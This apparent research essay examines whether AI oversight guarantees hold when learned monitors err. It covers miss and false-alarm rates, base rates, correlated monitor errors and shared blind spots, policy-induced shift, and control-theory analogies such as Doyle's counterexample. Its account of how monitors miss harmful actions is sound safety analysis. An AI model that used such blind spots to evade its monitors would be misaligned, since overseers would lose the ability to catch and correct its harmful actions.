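# Do oversight guarantees hold when the learned monitor makes mistakes?

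## Oversight protocols and monitor errors

AI agents are programs, mostly built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, browsing the internet and calling other software. Some of these actions can do harm, and developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will never take one. A common safeguard is to have a second system check each action before it takes effect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call this a core approach to oversight and say that the second system is now commonly another language model, which reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

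A *monitor* is a model or classifier that evaluates a system's behaviour and outputs a verdict or a suspicion score. A monitor prevents nothing by itself, so it needs an *oversight protocol*, a fixed rule that turns its outputs into actions such as allow, block or send to review. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise describes monitoring that detects concerning behaviour, with the detection triggering an automated safeguard or a human review. A *stated guarantee* is the bound on harm that designers claim for a protocol and the assumptions behind that claim.

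The proofs of many such guarantees assume that the monitor's verdict is correct, so an action judged harmless counts as harmless in every later step. Real monitors, however, make mistakes. Control engineers have made the same kind of assumption for sixty years, because a controller often has to act on an estimate of something it cannot measure exactly. They have worked out conditions under which treating the estimate as exact does not worsen performance.

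### A protocol and its guarantee

A bare-bones protocol needs one agent, one monitor and two thresholds.

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The monitor gives the action a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score lies below the lower threshold, the action goes ahead. If it lies above the upper threshold, the protocol blocks the action. Anything in between goes to a reviewer (a person, or a slower and more expensive model), who allows it or stops it.

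An action counts as flagged if its score reaches the lower threshold, whether a block or a review follows. Real deployments have more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for the company's internal traffic, starting with probes on a model's internal activations and ending with an automated investigation, followed by a human response. AI control schemes, which aim to keep agents safe even if the agents try to evade detection, have the same general form. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes a monitor that reviews actions and flags the dangerous ones.

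Suppose the operator promises that the chance of a harmful action taking effect within a year is below 1%, and argues as follows. Every harmful action scores above the lower threshold, so the protocol flags it. The protocol blocks each flagged action or sends it to a reviewer, who stops it if it is harmful. Therefore no harmful action takes effect, and the 1% allows for power cuts, software faults and occasional mistakes in review.

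The first step of the argument assumes a perfect monitor, one that scores every harmful action above the threshold. This is an empirical claim about a learned model, and without it the argument yields no bound. The assumption is easy to overlook because the other steps concern a rule that the operator wrote and can inspect.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that, for any time budget T, there is a plan on which an always-correct gatekeeper must run for about T. The plan runs the gatekeeper on itself, waits up to T for a verdict, and then does the opposite, so any verdict that arrives in time is wrong. Randomisation does not avoid this limit, because a randomised gatekeeper that is right at least two thirds of the time on every plan can be turned into a deterministic one. The plan is contrived, and the theorem leaves room for a fast monitor that is right about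 nearly everything an agent does in practice. Such a monitor would still have an error rate, and the oversight guarantee would have to start from that rate.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor passes as harmless, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines these rates over unsafe and safe text respectively, and matches them to type II and type I errors in statistical testing. It counts both per sequence of steps, and a single alarm at any step flags the whole sequence. The unit matters because false alarms accumulate over steps. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of individual actions will flag 63% of harmless tasks that take a hundred actions each.

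Take, then, a deployment that proposes 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful. Per action, the monitor has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The reviewer, for the moment, never errs. An average day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Harmless actions | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| All actions | 100.94 | 9,899.06 | 10,000 |

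So the protocol raises about 100 flags a day, and fewer than 1% of them are right. Most are wrong even though the monitor is decent, because the *base rate*, the share of harmful cases among all cases, is only 1 in 10,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example of the same calculation. In its example, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

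Axelsson then worked through the example of a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records. With a detector that misses nothing and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The share of true alarms therefore depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. In the example of the 10,000 actions, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 10,500 for half its flags to be right.

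In this example 99 in 100 alarms are false, which bears on the assumption that the reviewer never errs. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he inferred from studies of plant operators that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The reviewer's mistakes add to the monitor's misses, because the reviewer sees only what the monitor has flagged. If the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and the reviewer stops 80% of those, the protocol catches 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

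A human check can also run in parallel with the monitor. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a workflow that fails only when the person and the AI both miss the same hazard. In its example, a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an assistant finds 70%, so their miss rates of 20% and 30% multiply to 6% if the errors are independent. When the person reviews only what the AI flags, the catch rates multiply instead. That review can clear false alarms, but it cannot catch hazards the AI missed.

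Only about one in 198,000 passed actions is harmful, so a "harmless" verdict is correct 99.9995% of the time. But the operator relies on that verdict more than 3.5 million times a year, so about 18 harmful actions pass each year.

### How risk builds up over a year

If each harmful action slips through with probability m, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

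1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of m = 5% and one harmful action a day, the chance that at least one takes effect passes 50% after 14 days and reaches 99.4% after 100. Over a year, about 18 harmful actions would take effect on average. Keeping the chance of any taking effect below 1% over a year would require a miss rate of about 1 in 36,000, roughly 1,800 times lower than 5%.

The assumption that misses are independent from day to day may well be false. If one agent tries the same harmful action every day, the monitor might either catch it every time or never catch it. With a 5% miss rate, the chance of any harm in the year is then only 5%, but in the bad case harm occurs on all 365 days, so the expected number of harmful actions is still about 18. The chance of at least one miss in a year can never be lower than the chance of a miss on a single day, so the 1% promise fails however misses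 on different days are related.

The operator also could not easily confirm a miss rate of 1 in 36,000. A test would need roughly 109,000 actions known to be harmful, with no misses, to support that rate with 95% confidence. The deployment produces one harmful action a day, so collecting that many would take about 300 years. The operator can also look for misses among the passed actions with an *audit*, a costly check that reveals, more or less reliably, whether a case was harmful. At the present 5% miss rate, random audits would find one missed action in about 198,000 checks.

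Some guarantees allow for error from the start. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a spending gate that admits an agent's action only if the predicted cost plus a safety margin fits the budget. The gate sets the margin from the predictor's past errors, which keeps the probability of a breach to at most δ for each action, so the expected number of breaches over K admitted actions is at most Kδ. If the same bound is applied to harmful actions, with a δ of one in 198,000 and 3.6 million actions a year, the limit is about 18 a year. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A gate whose decisions influence what the agent tries next could break that condition.

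### Adding a second monitor

An operator with a miss rate 1,800 times too high will think of adding monitors. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and that the protocol flags an action if either score is high enough. Multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The two separate rates do not settle the matter, though. If both monitors miss the same tenth of the harmful actions, the joint miss rate is 10% and the second monitor contributes only false alarms. If they miss entirely different tenths, it is 0%. Any value in between is possible, and 1% is the right answer only when the errors are independent. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

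joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) ).

Safety engineers often use a separate term for the probability of failures with a common cause. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, considers two protective barriers that depend on the same sensor, power supply, software process or maintenance procedure. Let q_cc be the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ the probabilities that each fails independently. The combined probability of failure is q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂. If q₁ and q₂ are each 1 in 100 and q_cc is 1 in 1,000, the common cause accounts for about 91% of the combined probability. Adding more barriers exposed to the same cause would hardly reduce it.

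Two experiments measured how often independently written programs fail on the same inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson gave 27 programmers, who worked without contact, the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The resulting programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the screening. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, where independence predicts 115. The main cause was that many programs, across models and programming languages, computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle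 that contains them.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, reducing the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But if the programs had failed independently, there would have been 115 coincidences among the 1,128 pairs, or about 0.3 failures for an average trio. Voting mostly removed the effect of the occasional program that failed very often (the worst single program failed 10,469 times, the worst trio 419) and left the shared mistakes in place.

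Language models that act as judges have the same trouble. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier models from different providers on preference datasets, where the judge has to pick the better of two responses. Each was 91–93% accurate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Put ρ = 0.56 into the formula above and two monitors that each miss 10% jointly miss about 6%. (Whether errors on preference data resemble errors on harmful actions is an open question, so that 6% is only an illustration.)

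Better models may not solve this either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The researchers also had some models grade others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given it too. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches could likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself.

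Part of the correlation between monitors' errors needs no common origin, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 80% of harmful actions are easy to spot, with a miss rate of 2.5%, and 20% are hard, with a miss rate of 40%. The average miss rate is 10%. If two monitors have these rates and their errors are independent on any given action, both miss 3.25% of harmful actions, more than three times the product of their averages. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found this effect when language models had to work out what their teammates knew in the card game Hanabi. Differences in difficulty, together with each model's accuracy, were enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Using a mix of different models did not change that part of the correlation.

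An average miss rate can even hide a kind of harmful action that the monitor always misses. For example, one monitor might miss 5% of each of 20 kinds of harmful action, while another catches all actions of 19 kinds and none of the twentieth. If the kinds are equally common in the test set, both monitors have an average miss rate of 5%. But if all the harmful actions in a later month are of the twentieth kind, the second monitor will miss all of them.

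Comparing monitors will not expose a blind spot they share, because they will agree with each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes a partial remedy that needs no labelled data. The method uses contradictions among the models' answers to put a lower bound on how much error they share. It cannot detect a shared error that is internally consistent, because such an error produces no contradictions.

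### A finite budget for risk

The operator could also keep the one monitor and lower its threshold. What that costs depends on how the scores are distributed. A common textbook model has harmless and harmful actions follow two normal curves of equal width. For the monitor in the example, the centres of the curves must then lie 3.97 standard deviations apart, and the rest follows:

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Flags a day | Chance of a miss within a year |
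|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 11 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 101 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.36% | 1,001 | 73% |
| 52% | 0.0028% | about 5,250 | 1% |

The promise is within reach, provided the protocol flags more than half of everything the agent does.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turned this trade-off into a theorem. The setting is a system that proposes changes to its own parameters, one per step, and a classifier that accepts or rejects each change. The miss rates of all N steps may add up to no more than a fixed budget B. Scrivens asks how many safe changes the gate can accept at most, if every step offers one, and the answer is

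U*(N, B) = N · A(B/N), with A(δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ).

Here A(δ) is the largest share of safe changes that any classifier can accept at miss rate δ, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the distance between the safe and unsafe cases in standard deviations. In the proof, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, implies that no classifier with miss rate δ can accept more than A(δ) of the safe changes. Splitting the budget evenly, with B/N per step, is best because the curve A flattens as δ grows.

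With Δ = 1 and B = 1, the gate can accept at most 9 safe changes in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. This limit keeps rising with the number of steps N, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of N, so the share of changes accepted falls towards zero. A committee of classifiers that outputs a single verdict is itself a classifier, so the same limit applies.

Applying this to the worked example requires accounting for the base rate, which Scrivens leaves out when adding up miss rates. With one harmful action in 10,000, a yearly promise of 1% corresponds to a budget of about 100. The example's monitor also separates its cases far better than Δ = 1. Under the normal-curve model, it could let through 48% of harmless actions for a year, as the last row of the table shows. That share would drop to 28% if the same 1% had to last ten years, and to 15% if it had to last a hundred.

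Scrivens lists several cases that the theorem does not cover. The theorem requires that safe and unsafe changes overlap in whatever features the classifier uses, and that the changes come from a continuous space. Short deployments, of perhaps a hundred steps with a generous budget, may never be limited by the ceiling. An agent's actions are mostly text and commands, so the result does not strictly cover them, although the two steps of the proof would work for any gate with one fixed, concave curve. The paper seems to claim too much when it says the ceiling does not assume that the cases stay the same over time, because the even split is optimal only if the same curve A applies at every step.

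Scrivens also proposes an alternative, a gate that accepts a change only with a proof that it is safe, and so has a miss rate of zero. The proof works within a small region around a known safe setting, and the size of the region depends on how sensitive the system is to changes. In a trial on the small language model GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe, and the gate would have accepted 35% of proposals. But Scrivens estimated the model's sensitivity from sample measurements, with a safety factor of five. The guarantee of zero misses therefore still depends on an estimate, and holds if that estimate is a valid upper bound.

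### Acting on an estimate

In control theory, the *state* is the true condition of a system at a given moment, such as the position and speed of an aircraft. The *state estimate* is the controller's best guess at the state, made from imperfect measurements. In an oversight protocol, the state could be whether a proposed action is harmful, and the monitor's verdict serves as the state estimate.

*Certainty equivalence* means acting on the state estimate as if it were the true state. Under the *separation principle*, engineers can design the estimator and the controller independently without loss of performance, provided certain conditions hold. The best-known conditions are linear dynamics, a quadratic objective and Gaussian noise. The principle does not hold in general for nonlinear systems.

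An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state and how uncertain the controller will be later. A good controller may then choose some actions partly for the information they provide, which engineers call probing.

The worked example followed the separated design. One team measures the monitor on a test set and reports a 5% miss rate, and another team uses that figure to set the thresholds. This is safe if the thresholds, blocks and reviews don't affect the miss rate, but they can do so in ordinary ways. A blocked agent may try another route to the same end that the monitor has never encountered. If reviewers see only flagged actions, the operator collects no labels on the misses, and a monitor retrained on those labels learns nothing about them. A *policy-induced shift* is a change in the cases a monitor encounters, caused by the decisions taken on its outputs. Flight control,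 cancer screening, nuclear inspection and language model training all offer evidence on how large such effects can be. In each field, the question is whether the miss rate is a fixed property of the monitor or depends on the protocol.

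## The linear-quadratic-Gaussian regulator

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator is named after the best-known conditions for the separation principle. Its controller can treat the estimate as the true state without loss, because the size of the estimation error depends only on the system and its sensors, not on the controller's actions. This result applies to average cost, but safety margins that hold with perfect measurement can shrink to almost nothing when an estimator supplies the state.

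### The controller with a perfect measurement

Take a boat that has to hold its position along a line. At step k it lies at a distance xₖ from its mark, the engine pushes it by uₖ, and wind and current add a random displacement vₖ with mean zero and variance V:

xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + b·uₖ + vₖ.

The cost of each step is q·xₖ² + r·uₖ², where q sets the penalty for being off target and r sets the penalty for using fuel. The aim is to minimize the average cost per step over a long run.

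Suppose first that the controller knows xₖ exactly. The solution works backwards from the last step. If the expected cost from step k+1 onwards is P·x² plus a constant, then at step k the controller has to minimise

q·x² + r·u² + P·(a·x + b·u)² + P·V.

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −L·x, with L = abP / (r + b²P).

Substituting this control into the expression gives P one step earlier as q + a²P − (abP)² / (r + b²P). This is the Riccati equation, and over many steps P settles at a fixed value.

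When all the coefficients are 1, the fixed value satisfies P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and L = P/(1 + P) = 0.618. At each step the engine cancels about 62% of the distance from the mark. The average cost is P·V = 1.618. The variance V affects this cost but does not appear in L, so the best gain is the same however large the disturbances are.

### The Kalman filter

Now suppose the boat has only a noisy position sensor, yₖ = xₖ + wₖ, whose error wₖ has variance W. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate x̂ₖ by alternating between two operations.

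1. It predicts the next position as a·x̂ₖ + b·uₖ.
2. It moves the prediction towards the new measurement by a fraction K of the difference between them.

The decisive step in the whole theory is a subtraction. The true next position is a·xₖ + b·uₖ + vₖ. When the filter's prediction is taken away from it, the term b·uₖ cancels, and the prediction error is

a·(xₖ − x̂ₖ) + vₖ.

If Σ is the error variance after a measurement, the variance of the next prediction is therefore M = a²Σ + V. The best fraction is K = M/(M + W), and the next measurement reduces the variance to MW/(M + W). Neither the control nor the measured values appear in these formulas, so the controller is equally uncertain after a violent manoeuvre and with the engine stopped, and an engineer can calculate every future error variance before the boat leaves port. If all coefficients are 1 and the starting state is known exactly,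 Σ takes the values 0, 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13 and converges to about 0.618.

The cancellation needs two things. The dynamics must be linear, and the filter must know exactly what push the engine delivered.

### Why acting on the estimate is optimal

Completing the square in the cost expression shows that any stabilising controller has the average cost

P·V + (r + b²P) · E[(u + L·x)²],

where E stands for the expected value. With a perfect measurement the controller can make the second term zero by choosing u = −L·x. With a noisy one it cannot, because it doesn't know x. But the error x − x̂ is uncorrelated with anything the controller can compute from its data, and so

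E[(u + L·x)²] = E[(u + L·x̂)²] + L²Σ.

The controller can remove the first part by choosing u = −L·x̂, but not the second, since Σ does not depend on the control. The best rule based on these measurements is therefore to apply the old gain to the estimate. For the boat, measurement noise raises the average cost by 0.618, from 1.618 to 2.236.

The estimate has to be the right one. If the boat applies the gain 0.618 directly to the raw sensor reading, the average cost is 2.618, and the gain is no longer the best for that kind of information:

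| Information used | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 0.618 | 1.618 |
| Kalman estimate | 0.618 | 2.236 |
| Raw reading | 0.618 | 2.618 |
| Raw reading, gain retuned | 0.41 | 2.261 |

A team that uses raw readings must know the sensor noise to choose the gain, so the two design jobs are no longer separate. The filter avoids this because its estimate x̂ is the conditional mean, the expected value of the state given all the data so far. An uncalibrated suspicion score is more like a raw reading than a conditional mean.

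### Separation, certainty equivalence and the dual effect

Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, distinguish two properties that textbooks often conflate. Separation holds when some optimal controller uses the data only through the conditional mean of the state, x̂ₖ. Certainty equivalence is a special case. Let φₖ(xₖ) be the optimal control when the controller sees the state perfectly and there is no noise. Certainty equivalence holds if the optimal control in the noisy problem is φₖ(x̂ₖ). Derpich and Yüksel trace the term to economics, where Herbert Simon and Henri Theil studied the property in the 1950s.

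*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) credits the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum with the idea of the dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse had already published a formal definition of the effect, and a theorem based on that definition, in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (1974).

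The definition compares two runs of the same system. Let ω stand for all the random draws, meaning the initial state, the disturbances and the sensor noise. One run uses an arbitrary sequence of controls u, the other uses no control at all, and both have the same ω. For a single state variable, let

Mʳₖ = E[(xₖ − x̂ₖ)ʳ | all data up to step k]

be the r-th central moment of the state, a measure of how uncertain the controller is at step k. For r = 2 it is the error variance. The control has *no dual effect of order r* if, for every control sequence u and every j ≤ k, with probability one,

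E[Mʳₖ | yʲ(ω, u), u] = E[Mʳₖ | yʲ(ω, 0), 0],

where yʲ(ω, u) denotes the measurements up to step j in the run with controls u. The boat meets this condition, because its error variance follows the same sequence of values whatever the engine does.

The theorem covers linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, but allows any measurement function, including nonlinear ones. Bar-Shalom and Tse stated that certainty equivalence holds for all choices of the cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of order two, so engineers can check either property. Systems in which actions change what the controller can learn need different methods.

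### An error in the 1974 proof

If the control has no dual effect, certainty equivalence follows. Designers rely on this half of the theorem. The converse, that certainty equivalence rules out a dual effect, is wrong, and Derpich and Yüksel found a gap in its proof.

The original argument went roughly as follows. Suppose that the control at one step affects the later uncertainty, and so affects a later part of the cost. For certainty equivalence to hold, the certainty-equivalent control would have to minimise that part of the cost as well. But this control changes with r, the weight on control effort at that step, while the later part of the cost does not depend on r, so its minimum cannot move with r. The later uncertainty therefore cannot depend on the control. The argument fails when the estimate is zero, because the certainty-equivalent control is then zero for every r and there is no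 contradiction.

In their counterexample, the boat starts at a position x₁ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each disturbance has variance 1. The sensor gives no information at step 1 and reports only the sign of x₂ at step 2. The estimate at step 1 is zero, so the certainty-equivalent push is also zero.

With a = b = 1, a push u₁ makes x₂ normal with mean u₁ and variance 2. Without a push, the two signs are equally likely, and learning the sign reduces the average error variance from 2 to 0.73. A push of 1.41 (one standard deviation) makes one sign much more likely than the other, and learning the sign then reduces the variance only to 1.12. After a very large push, the sign is almost certain in advance, so learning it barely reduces the variance. The control thus has a dual effect. But a push of zero is both the best for holding position and the most informative,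 so certainty equivalence holds for every choice of weights. The success of a certainty-equivalent rule is therefore not evidence that actions leave the information unchanged.

Derpich and Yüksel also showed that the 1974 condition is stronger than separation requires, because it must hold for every sequence of actions, including absurd ones. Under their weaker condition, the average error covariance only has to be the same for all control policies in some set that contains an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. This is sufficient for certainty equivalence in the same class of problems.

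One of their examples is a sensor that is exact near the mark and noisy far from it. If the boat's starting position and disturbances never exceed 1 in size, and the coefficients are 1 as before, the sensor is exact up to a distance of 2.62 from the mark. The boat never gets that far under the optimal gain, so every measurement is exact and separation holds. The example violates the 1974 condition because a push of 7 would carry the boat into the noisy zone, but no sensible controller would push that hard. By analogy, an operator would have to show only that a monitor's miss rate is unaffected by the protocols worth using, not by every conceivable protocol.

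### Continuous time

The cancellation of b·u does not carry over directly to a controller that acts continuously. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) describes the assumption that it does as a common mistake in the early literature. The control term still cancels in the error equation, but the estimate is an expected value given the observed data, which depend on the control. A nonlinear control law makes the observations non-Gaussian, and a proof has to show that such a law does not extract extra information from them.

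Discrete time avoids the problem because there is always a gap between a measurement and its effect. The control does not affect the first measurement. The controller knows its first action, so it can subtract that action's effect from the second measurement, and so on by induction. At every step it can reconstruct what the sensors would have shown without control, so the information is the same under every control law. Georgiou and Lindquist prove the same for continuous control with any fixed delay, however short. They point out that several textbooks obtain the continuous-time error covariance as a limit of the discrete one, which is circular unless the author has first shown that the control does not affect the information.

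They repair the theory by restricting the control laws. A law is admissible if, for every possible path of the noise, the feedback equations have exactly one solution, and that solution depends only on the past. Among admissible laws, including nonlinear ones, the Kalman filter followed by the usual gain is optimal. The result extends to some non-Gaussian noise with sudden jumps, with the general conditional mean replacing the Kalman filter, as long as the resulting controller is admissible.

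That last condition can be hard to check. In one of Georgiou and Lindquist's examples, a parameter jumps up or down once at a random time, and the controller observes it through white noise. They could write down the filter and the gain, but they could not prove that the loop was admissible, so the controller's optimality remained a conjecture.

### A safety limit under the optimal controller

Nothing so far limits how far the boat can stray. Suppose there are rocks 4 units away on either side of the mark. With exact measurement and the gain 0.618, the boat's position has a standard deviation of 1.08, and the boat is more than 4 units from the mark in about one step in 4,600. If an engineer proves this bound for the exact state and then installs the Kalman filter, the controller is still optimal, but the standard deviation rises to 1.34 and the boat is beyond the limit in one step in 360.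 The average cost rises by 38%, while violations become nearly thirteen times as frequent.

No controller with this sensor can achieve the promised rate of one crossing in 4,600 steps, even though the model is exactly right and every assumption of the separation principle holds. Given the available data, the position one step ahead always has a variance of at least M = 1.618. Even a controller that ignores fuel and aims straight at the mark at every step therefore crosses the limit in one step in 600.

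### Gain margins with a perfect measurement

Models are rarely exactly right. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote the American military specification for flight control systems, which requires stability margins to allow for model errors, maintenance mistakes, and changes caused by the environment, manufacturing tolerances and wear. In an aircraft, the largest variation comes from altitude and speed, which change how strongly every control surface acts.

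The simplest such error multiplies each command u by an unknown factor g, so the actuator delivers g·u. The *gain margin* is the range of g for which the system remains stable. For a regulator that acts continuously on an exactly measured state, this range always includes all values from one half to infinity.

The case of one variable shows where the half comes from. Let the state obey ẋ = a·x + b·u with a > 0, so that it runs away if left alone. The continuous-time Riccati equation then gives

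b·L = a + √(a² + b²q/r),

which is at least 2a. With the faulty actuator the state obeys ẋ = (a − g·b·L)·x, and it decays as long as g exceeds a/(bL). That threshold is never more than one half, and there is no upper limit.

For more variables, the proof uses an inequality that Rudolf Kalman published in 1964. The feedback loop's response at each frequency is a point in the complex plane, and a loop whose response reaches −1 sustains its own oscillations. Kalman showed that an optimal regulator keeps the response at least 1 away from that point. The same inequality guarantees stability when the actuator lags by up to 60 degrees of phase. According to MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), stability is guaranteed if the real part of the relative error g − 1, which may be complex and vary with frequency, is at least −0.5. The formulation assumes, according to the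 notes, that the controller can measure every component of the state.

Lehtomaki and colleagues showed that, even then, the guarantee holds for several actuators only if the cost function penalizes each one separately. If the cost function includes products of different controls, the margin can be arbitrarily small. A failed or saturated actuator can also bring the effective gain below one half. This happened in a study of the Trident submarine's automatic depth control, where saturation of one of two actuators made the system unstable.

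Controllers that act at intervals have smaller margins than continuous-time controllers. Ian Postlethwaite (2000) noted in an email to an engineer that these margins approach the continuous-time values as the sampling rate rises. The boat, which corrects its position once per step, is stable only for g below 3.24, because a stronger engine overshoots the mark by more than the original error.

### Doyle's counterexample

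In 1978 John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, settled whether any such guarantee survives when a Kalman filter supplies the state. None does. Ursu and Toader call the article famous, and its argument needs only a system with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + g·u + w
y = x₁ + v.

Both variables grow without control. The control acts on x₂, the sensor measures only x₁, and the same disturbance w enters both equations. The disturbance has intensity σ, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is the average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The designer believes that g = 1.

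Both halves of the design have simple solutions. The optimal control is u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects both estimates at the rate d·(y − x̂₁), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The stability of the whole loop depends on the roots of a polynomial of degree four, in which g appears only in the last two coefficients:

- linear term: d + f − 4 + 2(g − 1)·d·f
- constant term: 1 + (1 − g)·d·f

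Stability requires every coefficient to be positive, and the constant term is positive only if g < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, f and d are both 4.236 and their product is 17.94. The loop is therefore unstable if the actuator is more than 5.6% too strong. A full stability test also gives a lower limit of 0.921 for g, so the loop is also unstable if the actuator is 8% too weak. If the controller could measure both variables, the same gain f would keep the system stable for every g above 0.47.

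| Weights q and σ | f and d | Actuator error that destabilises the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | +5.6% |
| 96 | 12 | +0.7% |
| 9,996 | 102 | +0.01% |

Both f and d exceed 4 whatever the weights, so the upper margin is always less than 1/16, or 6.25%. Raising q makes the controller more aggressive, and raising σ makes the filter more responsive. Both changes shrink the margin towards zero, although Doyle remarked that engineers often regarded them as ways of making a design less sensitive to errors.

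The reason is that the subtraction that made separation work no longer fully cancels the control. The filter predicts the effect of the command u, but the actuator delivers g·u, so the difference, (g − 1)·u, becomes part of the estimation error. The control now influences the error, the error influences the next control, and this additional loop can be unstable. Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that the regulator's margins survive at the plant if the filter's internal model changes along with the plant, but a real filter's model stays the same when the actuator changes.

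Doyle's result is consistent with the separation principle. When g is exactly 1, the average cost in the example is 401, and no controller that uses the same measurements can do better. The average cost would be 21 if both variables were measured exactly, and the large gap is a sign that this system is hard to control through this sensor. When g is 1.1, deviations double about every 7.6 time units and the average cost is infinite.

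Lehtomaki and colleagues considered the counterexample extreme. They also reported that designs can look reasonable in simulations over time and still have inadequate margins. One published design they showed had a phase margin below 10 degrees, compared with the 60 degrees the regulator would have had with perfect measurement. In other cases, the filter makes the loop more robust. For the boat, adding the Kalman filter widens the stable range from g < 3.24 to g < 6, because the filter responds only partly to each reading and so reduces the overshoot. An engineer therefore cannot predict from the regulator alone whether adding the filter will make the loop more or less robust, and has to examine the complete loop.

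The separation principle is a theorem about average cost that applies when the filter's model is exact, so it does not establish a safety margin, which is a claim about limits or a range of models. If a margin's proof assumes perfect measurement, the margin needs a new proof with the estimator in the loop. So does a shield built for perfect perception, or an oversight guarantee whose proof assumes the monitor's verdict is correct.

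### Recovering the margin

Control engineers soon found ways to recover the margin. In *Robustness with observers*, Doyle and Stein (1979) described an adjustment to the estimator that brings the loop's behaviour as close as desired to what it would be if every state were measured. Huibert Kwakernaak had earlier proposed a corresponding adjustment to the regulator. Both methods became known as loop transfer recovery. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications for finite-dimensional SISO control systems* (2025) describes Kwakernaak's method as a way to design for performance and Doyle and Stein's as a way to design for robustness.

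The engineer adjusts the estimator by designing the Kalman filter as if a large disturbance entered the plant at the same point as the control. The resulting filter relies less on its prediction of the control's effect and more on the measurements, so an error in the assumed actuator gain distorts its estimate less.

Doyle's example shows how harmful this can be. The engineer keeps the regulator with q = 1 but designs the filter as if the only disturbance entered at the actuator, with an intensity of their choosing. The real disturbance still has σ = 1.

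| Filter designed for | Stable range of g | Average cost when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The real disturbance | 0.92 to 1.06 | 401 |
| Fictitious noise of 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | about 1,020 |
| Fictitious noise of 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.46 | about 11,000 |
| Fictitious noise of 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 240,000 |

The stable range approaches the range with perfect measurement, 0.47 to infinity, but the filter passes more and more sensor noise to the actuator. Tolerating errors of about 20% in either direction multiplies the minimum cost by two and a half, and recovering nearly the whole margin multiplies it by about 600. This system is unusually awkward, and the increase can be far smaller in ordinary designs. But no other filter can bring the average cost below that of the Kalman filter for the real noise, which is the lowest possible.

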